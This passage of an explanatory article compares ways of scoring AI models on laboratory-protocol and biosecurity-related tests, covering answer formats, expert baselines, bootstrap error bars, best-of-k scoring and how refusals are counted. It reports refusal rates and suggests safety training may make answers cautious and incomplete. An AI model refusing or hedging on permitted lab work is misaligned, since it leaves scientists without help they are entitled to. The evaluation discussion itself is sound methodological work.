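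Adding more options makes guessing harder but increases the risk of accidentally including another valid answer. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) compared a model's answers to 981 exam questions with five options and with ten, using extra options borrowed from elsewhere. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. Fewer lucky guesses alone would have lowered it by less than one percentage point. The model got 115 questions right only with five options, and on 102 of these it chose a borrowed option when given ten.

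Some of those borrowed options were presumably wrong but tempting. Others may have been correct, especially where a question asked which statement was *not* true, since many statements taken from another question would correctly answer it.

### ProtocolQA in both forms

ProtocolQA is the best-known protocol test with both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. FutureHouse chose multiple choice because it didn't trust automatic grading in 2024, but Rodriques said at the time that it was important to check the results by having people grade open answers. OpenAI later made a 108-question short-answer version, which it considers harder and more realistic.

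These are the available scores:

| Test-taker | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 79% | Median 42%, with a higher benchmark of 54% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | – |
| o1-preview | 81% | – |
| Best model in OpenAI's August 2025 comparison (o3) | – | Below 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | Below 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct |

The short-answer scores come from OpenAI's own reports, including the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Recent system cards seem to give only the short-answer version. Li and colleagues measured the 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

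The experts' scores differ by 37 points, but the format may not be the only reason. The two groups were different people. FutureHouse's evaluators could use any tools except AI chatbots, while OpenAI says only that its 19 scientists had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The questions may not have been identical either, since FutureHouse kept a fifth of LAB-Bench private. How the written answers were marked could also have affected the scores.

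OpenAI called the 54% figure the "consensus" score in its earlier reports, but the 80th percentile in its September 2026 card. For another of its tests, OpenAI explains a consensus score as the result of taking the experts' most common response to each question, whereas an 80th percentile is the score that about a fifth of the experts exceeded. The median of 42% is the better figure to compare with the 79%, because it describes a typical expert.

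Blind guessing explains little of the difference. If every question had four options, the correction would lower 79% to 72%, which is 30 points above the median. Recognizing the right answer or eliminating wrong ones could explain more. If the first group of experts could also have written the right fix for 42% of the questions, they would have needed to choose correctly on 64% of the others to reach 79%. That seems plausible for people who know the field and can rule out an option or two.

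Graders using the short-answer keys may also reject good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two other tests and found that many questions relied on them to show what kind of answer was wanted. They then kept only the questions that both human annotators considered specific enough and uniquely answerable, which removed more than half. OpenAI's version has 108 questions, the same number as ProtocolQA's public set, so OpenAI apparently dropped few or none, though it may have reworded some. Even when the cause of a failure is clear, there may be several ways to fix the procedure.

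GPT-6 Astra's scores somewhat support this suspicion. OpenAI calls it the most capable model the company has broadly released. It scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which has subtler errors and uses unpublished protocols, well above the experts' 80th percentile of 36.4%. Yet it scored slightly below the median expert on the short-answer ProtocolQA, where the errors are supposedly egregious. Overly narrow answer keys would help explain this, since even a better model gets no credit for correct answers missing from the key. Safety training is another possible cause, because a cautious, incomplete answer can lose points without being counted as a refusal. Biologists could look for the cause by reviewing the answers that OpenAI's grader rejected.

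No model in the table has a score in both columns. The closest comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% on the multiple-choice version and the newer GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% on the free-response version. If Astra would do at least as well as Sol when given the options, then the format, the marking and the refusals together lowered its score by more than 40 points, similar to the experts' 37-point drop.

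### ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench

Ivanov compared ProtocolQA with BioLP-bench and found that GPT-4o did about as well as an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one test and more than twice as well on the other. A commenter replied that experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, while o1-preview scored 81% and 36%. By these figures, BioLP-bench was about twice as hard for experts and model alike, and o1-preview was roughly at expert level on each test.

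Ivanov accepted that the o1-preview results were consistent, but he did not think they resolved the discrepancy between GPT-4o and Claude. He also doubted that the experts were comparable, because he had used graduate students for BioLP-bench and FutureHouse had used PhD-level scientists.

A difference in overall difficulty explains why everyone scores lower on BioLP-bench than on ProtocolQA, but not why one model's score drops so much more than the other's. Guessing doesn't explain this either. Correcting for guessing among four options would lower the ProtocolQA scores from 53% and 48% to 37% and 31%, a ratio of 1.2, while the ratio on BioLP-bench is 2.4. Perhaps the two models were similarly good at recognising a fix, but one was better at finding an error unaided, though the tests differ in more than format.

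The drop from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the newer test, and Laurent and colleagues attribute this to both written answers and more realistic tasks. Many of the questions are also new. These results therefore don't show how much removing the answer options alone would have lowered the scores.

### Identical questions with and without options

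Controlled studies remove most of these complications by giving the same models the same questions in both formats. None of them used laboratory protocols.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on 2,576 medical questions, first with the options and then without, using another model to judge the written answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on one day's news questions in both formats. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) used 670 problems about the atmosphere. The models either picked one of four options or wrote a program to calculate the answer.

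| Study | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31, or about 24 to 40 depending on the model |
| News questions | 86.9% | 70.2% to 71.1% | About 16 |
| Atmospheric science problems | – | – | 12 to 39, depending on the model and the treatment of faulty keys |

Correcting for blind guessing would again close only a small part of the gap, about 6 of the 31 points on the medical questions and about 3 of the 16 on the news questions.

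These drops don't all measure the same thing. Some medical questions may be impossible to answer properly without their options. Calculating an atmospheric quantity also requires a working program, which puts models that code badly at a disadvantage.

Chandak and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence because they first removed the questions that lacked a single clear answer. On the remaining questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models scored more than 20 points lower without the options. Options therefore help models a great deal even when the free-response version is fair.

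They also compared the formats question by question on their mathematics problems. The multiple-choice and written results had an agreement of only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to which problems a model can solve.

Memorization doesn't seem to be the main reason for high multiple-choice scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen some of the questions before. But their accuracy stayed high on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

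It is less clear whether the format changes the ranking of models. The order of the six chatbots stayed the same on the news questions, although the weaker ones lost more. In Chandak and colleagues' study, several models moved up or down significantly. The two models that lost most on the medical questions were those Google had specialised for medicine. A laboratory choosing between models would be wise to look at free-response results, particularly if it is considering a smaller or specialised model.

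In structural biology, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.3% on multiple-choice questions and 28.4% on an open-ended version, according to R&D World's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 system card. This 60-point drop is far larger than those in the controlled studies. But it's unclear from the summary whether the questions are otherwise the same, so the open-ended ones may simply be harder.

All these studies used questions that were supposed to have one right answer. An adaptation question has several, so removing its options could also lower scores because the key may not include the adaptation the model proposes.

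### Selecting every correct statement

Several formats fall between ordinary multiple choice and a fully written answer. In the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio, each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones. OpenAI runs the test with 322 questions and gives credit only for answers that include every true statement and no false one.

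This makes guessing almost useless. A test-taker who chose a combination at random would be right once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

People who know most of the answer can still score low under this scoring. If mistakes were independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get full credit on 66% of questions with four statements, but on only 35% of those with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. With seven statements per question, that score would be consistent with judging about 80% of the statements correctly, so it doesn't mean the virologists knew little.

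Language models are also less accurate when they can choose several answers instead of one. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the best explanation for a set of observations, allowing more than one selection lowered every model's accuracy by between 4 and 28 points, and the smallest model's accuracy fell the most. The study suggests that a model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by ranking the options, but when it can select several, it has to decide whether each one is good enough.

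For adaptation items, the main advantage is that the key can mark several adaptations as correct. In the first set of Bradford options, A and B would both be right, so the author wouldn't need to disguise or remove either. But if the author still believed B was wrong, an expert who selected both would get no credit.

A related method is to show the model one option at a time and ask whether it is correct. When Chandak and colleagues tried this on their mathematics problems, the average score was about 50%, close to the 52% for written answers. But agreement on individual problems was still only 0.43, so the method was often wrong about which problems the model could solve.

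### Sharing options between questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the answer options for many questions. The model sees all the questions and has to match each one with an answer from the pool, so eliminating three options no longer leaves just one.

A test builder can also use the pool to test whether a model recognizes when no listed answer is right. The builder deletes the correct answers to some questions and allows the model to reply "none". The *false-answer rate* is how often the model answers those questions anyway, and the *false-abstention rate* is how often it replies "none" when the right answer is still listed. A protocol test could use this method to catch models that always report a problem, even when a protocol contains only a harmless change.

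This would suit error items better than adaptation items. "The buffer contains a detergent that colours the dye" is probably the right answer to only one question in the pool. But "Run new standards under the same conditions as the samples" is good advice for dozens of assays, so the pool would soon contain valid answers scored as wrong.

### Short answers and closed questions about a free answer

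A short answer marked against a reference answer, as in the open version of ProtocolQA, removes the clues that options provide and keeps marking fairly simple. This works best if the question is specific enough to have one answer, such as a question about the cause of a blue blank. The author can also ask for a number, which a program can mark. For example, a scientist mixes 4 µl of sample with 200 µl of dye in a plate, where the liquid is 0.6 cm deep, and reads 0.24 mg/ml off the old cuvette curve. The test-taker has to find the true concentration, which is 0.40 mg/ml.

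Another possibility is to let the test-taker write a complete procedure and then have the grader answer closed questions about it. For the plate-reader item, one question could be:

"Which standards does the procedure use?"

- New ones in the plate, with the same volumes as the samples
- New ones in the plate, with different volumes
- The old cuvette curve
- It doesn't say

Both good adaptations lead to the first answer, although they use different volumes. The grader reports what the procedure contains instead of judging how good it is, and the test builder decides separately which combinations of answers pass. Graders should find it easier to agree on these facts than on whether an answer "handles calibration appropriately". As with a rubric, someone has to anticipate what matters, so a procedure that reuses the old curve but corrects it for the liquid's depth would need its own option.

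The test-taker must not see these questions before finishing the procedure, because they would reveal that the standards are important, just as multiple-choice options do.

### Cost and other trade-offs

Multiple choice isn't always cheaper overall, even though it is cheap to mark. Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models on two sets of questions. Testing with written answers, which another model matched to a reference answer, cost no more than multiple choice and sometimes less, because the tested models wrote longer responses when given options. For a protocol test, the larger expense is likely to be the experts' time spent writing distractors for multiple-choice questions or keys and rubrics for written answers.

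| Format | Cost | Repeatability of marking | Guessing | Tolerance of valid alternatives | Closeness to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Good distractors take time; marking is nearly free | Complete | 25% with four options, and more with elimination | None: a valid distractor counts as wrong | Low |
| Select all that apply | Every statement needs checking; marking is nearly free | Complete | 6% with four statements, 0.1% with ten | Good for listed alternatives, if the author recognises them as valid | Low |
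| Short answer with a reference | No distractors; a person or model has to compare each answer | High if there is one clear answer | Very little, unless the test-taker can list several answers | Low, unless the key includes the alternatives | Moderate: close to diagnosing a failure |
| Free answer with closed questions or a rubric | Most expert time, and the most marking | Depends on the wording and the judge | Little, though long answers can pick up stray credit | High, if the criteria describe what each step must achieve | Highest of the written formats |

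## Human baselines, error bars and what a reported score shows

A model's score on a protocol test depends on how its marked answers are combined. For BenchBench-Protocol, Sivakumar and colleagues averaged a model's ten scores for each task and then averaged the 149 tasks. GLM 5.2 scores 36.9% by this method. It would score 42.0% if its unreadable responses were excluded, or 54.9% if only its best attempt at each task counted.

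Task weighting matters much less here. Every task counts equally, so protein biochemistry, which has 32 tasks, has 32 times the influence of chemical synthesis, which has one. If the nine fields counted equally instead, Claude Opus 5 would score 58.9% rather than 59.2%. Grok 4.5 would move just ahead of Inkling, but only because of the single chemical synthesis task.

A percentage alone doesn't show whether a model is good at the job. A score of 59.2% would be poor if scientists averaged 90% on the same tasks, but impressive if they averaged 40%.

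### Median, 80th-percentile and consensus baselines

An *expert baseline* is the score that human specialists get on the same items under stated conditions. Test builders may report the *median* expert's score or the *80th percentile*, which about a fifth of the experts exceed. They may also report a *consensus* score, which they find by grading the experts' most common answers as if one person had given them.

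A consensus of experts can score higher than any of its members. Suppose three experts answer three multiple-choice questions and each gets a different one wrong. Each scores 67%, but two of the three are right on every question, so the consensus scores 100%. A consensus can also score badly if most of the experts make the same mistake, such as reusing an old cuvette curve for a plate. Consensus is harder to define for free-response questions, because 12 people may word their answers in 12 ways and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

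Whether a model "beats experts" can depend on the baseline. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, on which the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% and the expert consensus scored 80%. Every model's score in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) falls between the two, so all of the models beat the 80th-percentile expert but none beat the consensus.

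Labels aren't always reliable either. OpenAI calls the virologists' 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test a median in its GPT-5.5 card but a mean in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). A median and a mean would differ if a few virologists did much better than the rest.

### TroubleshootingBench's 12 experts

OpenAI tested 12 experts with PhDs on TroubleshootingBench, the set of 156 questions about unpublished protocols. Their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. OpenAI uses this as an *indicative threshold*, meaning that a higher score counts as evidence, but not proof, that a model has reached a worrying level of capability.

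With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best scores. In a random sample of 12 experts from a large population, there is a 7% chance that none of them beat the population's true 80th percentile, and a 7% chance that five or more do. A different 12 experts could easily have produced a threshold several points higher or lower.

The figure is also surprisingly low for people with doctorates answering questions about laboratory work. Specialization may be one reason. The question writers came from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, and a protein engineer may know little about growing viruses. An expert who gets 60% of the questions right in one field and 25% in the other three would score about 34% overall. A model that scores 48% in every field would beat that expert on the test, but the expert would give better advice to a laboratory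 in their own field.

The experts may also have been short of time, since the whole set would take 26 hours at ten minutes a question. OpenAI doesn't report how long the experts had, whether they could look things up or whether each of them answered every question. A scientist with a failed experiment can spend a day reading and ask a colleague.

The answer keys could also be wrong. If 30% of them rejected the answers that good scientists give, an expert who could solve 52% of the problems would score 36.4%. This would distort the comparison with models less than the other two problems, because a bad key lowers models' scores as well. It would matter more to anyone who reads a model's score as the share of problems it can solve.

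OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by publishing each expert's score inside and outside their specialty, along with the time they spent. As with ProtocolQA, specialists could check the answer keys by reviewing the answers the grader rejected.

### Whether models pass

In August 2025, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below 36.4%, including the best, o3. Newer models score above that level. OpenAI reported 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, slightly less than for GPT-5.5, and 48.4% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

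The 12-point margin is fairly large but not conclusive. If the 156 questions were independent, a 95% confidence interval around Astra's score would extend about 8 points either way. If Astra always got the three questions about each protocol all right or all wrong, the interval would extend about 14 points and include the threshold. However, the experts and the model answered questions from the same set, so some of the chance variation from the choice of questions affects both scores.

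OpenAI thinks the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which better models no longer get better scores, and is considering retiring it. Saturation at 48% is odd because it normally happens near 100%. Faulty answer keys could explain it, and could also explain Astra's low score on the short-answer ProtocolQA. Refusals are another possible explanation. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests, so its score could have stayed level while its ability improved.

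Passing the threshold also doesn't mean a model is reliable. Astra earned no credit on about half of the test, and someone who followed its advice wouldn't know in advance which half.

### Reviewers' judgement in place of a baseline

BenchBench-Protocol has no expert baseline. Sivakumar and colleagues instead rely on their reviewers' judgement that the tasks are answerable. This check is useful because two or more PhD scientists examined each task, and they would probably notice if a question lacked a fact needed to answer it or if a rubric included an absurd requirement.

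But judging that a question has a good answer is much easier than producing one. The reviewers also rated the rubrics, so they knew what a full answer contained. A biologist who reads "Runs new standards in the plate" will agree that a competent scientist should do this, but may still forget it when setting up an assay. Reviewers could therefore approve every criterion in a rubric that most of them would only half satisfy in their own answers.

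Claude Opus 5 scored higher than the other eight models, but the substitute doesn't show whether the model's 59.2% is below, equal to or above what a working biologist would get.

A small human baseline would help a good deal. Three specialists could each answer 30 tasks without seeing the rubrics, which would take 90 hours in total at an hour per task. If a specialist's scores typically varied by 20 points from task to task, their average over 30 tasks would be accurate to within about 7 points. That would show whether specialists score around 40% or around 80%, but not whether they narrowly beat the best model.

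### Refusals and unreadable answers

Sivakumar and colleagues scored refusals and unreadable responses as zero. This lowered GLM 5.2's score by about 5 points, because 12.1% of its responses were unreadable. It lowered the score of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which refused 7.1% of its attempts, by about 2.6 points.

The practical effect of failures depends on how they are distributed across tasks, which the average doesn't show. Gemini's 106 refusals could cover every attempt at ten tasks and six attempts at an eleventh. A scientist with one of those ten questions would then get no help, however often they asked. If the refusals were instead scattered across the whole test, asking a second time would nearly always work.

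When OpenAI assesses risk, it also reports a score that counts refusals as correct answers. Its reason is that safety training can hide what a model knows, so this score gives a cautious upper bound. Leaving the refusals out gives a figure in between. This table shows all three for GPT-6 Astra, with the middle column calculated on the assumption that every refusal originally scored zero:

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | OpenAI's threshold |
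|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% (about the 80th percentile) |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA, short answer | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% (80th percentile) |

How refusals are scored changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra fails if they count as wrong and passes otherwise. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.4 crossed the same threshold, going from 65% to 83.8%. But this test is also the only one of the four with a consensus threshold. Against the experts' 80th percentile of 63%, Astra would narrowly pass even with its refusals counted as wrong.

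Counting a refusal as correct makes sense when the concern is that someone might get around the model's safeguards, but not when a laboratory is choosing an assistant, because a refusal doesn't help the lab fix an experiment.

### Error bars when tasks share a protocol

The 149 tasks in BenchBench-Protocol come from only 96 protocols. For example, two tasks based on the Bradford protocol might cover how to move the assay to a plate and why the plate and the cuvette give different results. Both answers depend on the light path being shorter in the plate, so a model that doesn't account for this will probably lose points on both. The second task therefore adds less information than a task about an unrelated protocol would.

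An error bar that treats the tasks as independent is too narrow, so Sivakumar and colleagues *bootstrap* whole protocols. They draw 96 protocols at random from the set of 96, allowing repeats, and average the scores on all the tasks from the drawn protocols. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 5, it runs from 56.8% to 61.5%.

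How much difference this makes depends on the number of tasks per protocol, m, and on the correlation between scores on tasks that share a protocol, ρ. If every protocol has the same number of tasks, the error bar widens by this factor:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

BenchBench-Protocol has about 1.55 tasks per protocol. If scores on tasks from the same protocol had a correlation of 0.5, its error bars would be 13% wider than if the tasks were independent. TroubleshootingBench has three questions per protocol, so the same correlation would widen its error bars by 41%. Adding protocols therefore improves precision more than adding questions about each protocol.

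Resampling protocols gives unreliable intervals when there are very few of them. BenchBench-Protocol has four tasks on preparing media and reagents, drawn from two protocols. A resample of two protocols can contain only the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each. GPT-5.6 Luna happened to do about equally well on both, so every resample gave nearly the same average, and its 95% interval is misleadingly narrow, from 39.4% to 39.6%. Claude Opus 5 did much better on one than on the other, and its interval runs from 44.8% to 75.8%.

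Even a good interval covers only some of the uncertainty in a score. The interval for Claude Opus 5 extends about 2.4 points either way, but using a different judge raised the model's score by 10.6 points on a sample of tasks. Resampling the protocols can't measure this difference, because the same judge marked every answer.

### Best-of-k scoring

A *best-of-k* score counts only the best of k attempts at each task. Sivakumar and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly picking k of a model's ten attempts at random, keeping the highest score and averaging the results. With all ten attempts, Claude Opus 5 rises from 59.2% to 75.3%, and the order of several other models changes:

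| Model | One attempt | Best of two | Best of ten | Rank with one attempt | Rank with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 65.1% | 75.3% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 50.9% | 57.5% | 2 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 52.8% | 62.8% | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 49.7% | 57.7% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 45.3% | 52.7% | 5 | 8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 43.5% | 54.9% | 8 | 5 |

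Best-of-k scoring favours models whose answers vary. If one model always scores 50% and another scores 30% half the time and 70% the other half, both average 50%. With two attempts, the first model's best score is still 50%, but the second has a three-in-four chance of scoring 70% at least once, so its expected best score is 60%. Sivakumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent and followed the protocol's exact constraints more closely, while Kimi K3 produced both weaker answers and more complete ones.

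GLM 5.2 gains the most, 18.1 points, but part of this gain has little to do with better ideas. Unreadable responses lower its average by 5 points but hardly affect its best score when nine other attempts are available. Luck in the marking also inflates best-of-k scores. If ten answers were equally good and the judge gave each 45% or 55% at random, the highest score would almost certainly be 55%.

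Sivakumar and colleagues present best-of-k as an upper bound, reasoning that a scientist can compare several answers before acting on one. The scientist would reach 75.3% only by picking the answer with the highest rubric score every time, without seeing the rubric. Someone who chose at random would get 59.2%, and someone who found the best answer half the time and otherwise chose at random would get about 67%.

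Extra attempts may be least useful to the people who need the most help. A biologist who knows that each plate needs its own standard curve can discard the answers that reuse an old curve, but a beginner may prefer one of those answers because it involves less work.

### From a high score to help at the bench

Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that BenchBench-Protocol doesn't directly measure whether models improve the results of experiments. The same is true of the other written tests. To conclude from a high score that a model would help someone in a laboratory, one has to accept roughly this argument:

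1. The model earned its score with advice that would work.
2. The problems in the test resemble the ones that people have at the bench.
3. A lack of such advice is what keeps people from succeeding.
4. People can describe their problem to the model, recognize good advice and carry it out.
5. They couldn't easily get equally good help elsewhere.
6. Access to the model would therefore make their experiments succeed more often.

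The first premise is partly true at best, because graders compare the advice with an answer key and nobody tries it out. Astra earned credit on only about 57% of the TroubleshootingBench questions it answered. If an experiment had four separate faults and the model had a 57% chance of correcting each one, it would correct all four at the first attempt only about 11% of the time. The chance of eventual success is higher in real work, because a scientist can see that an experiment has failed again and ask for another suggestion, but each round takes time and materials.

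TroubleshootingBench satisfies the second premise fairly well, because scientists based the questions on protocols they had used themselves. But an expert has already chosen which symptoms to describe. Someone whose Bradford blank turned blue might not notice, or might tell the model only that the results looked strange. The test conditions can also be unusually favourable. Sivakumar and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, while a laboratory may use a cheaper one.

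OpenAI presents the third premise as a hypothesis. It suspects that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices. This is plausible, but some tacit knowledge is manual skill. A beginner can read exactly how to pipette 4 µl and still draw up 5. The fourth premise is also weakest for beginners, who have the most trouble judging advice, while the fifth is weakest for experienced scientists, who can ask colleagues.

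A randomized trial can test the conclusion without settling each premise. The closest example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), which studied 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result is a good reason not to treat test scores as a measure of practical help, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. In a trial of 153 people split evenly between two groups, if about half of each group succeeded, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points wouldn't be statistically significant, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might make better use of the same advice.

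A bigger limitation is that the trial's models date from mid-2025, when every model in OpenAI's comparison still scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. The trial therefore doesn't show whether models that score above the threshold, such as GPT-6 Astra, would help novices. Testing that would require a new trial with current models.

Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, with refusals counted as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and it says further laboratory studies may change this assessment. A company deciding on safeguards can reasonably act on such indirect evidence, because waiting for a trial could be dangerous. A laboratory deciding whether to trust a model's protocol has less reason to rely on this evidence, since it can first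 try the protocol on a cheap sample.
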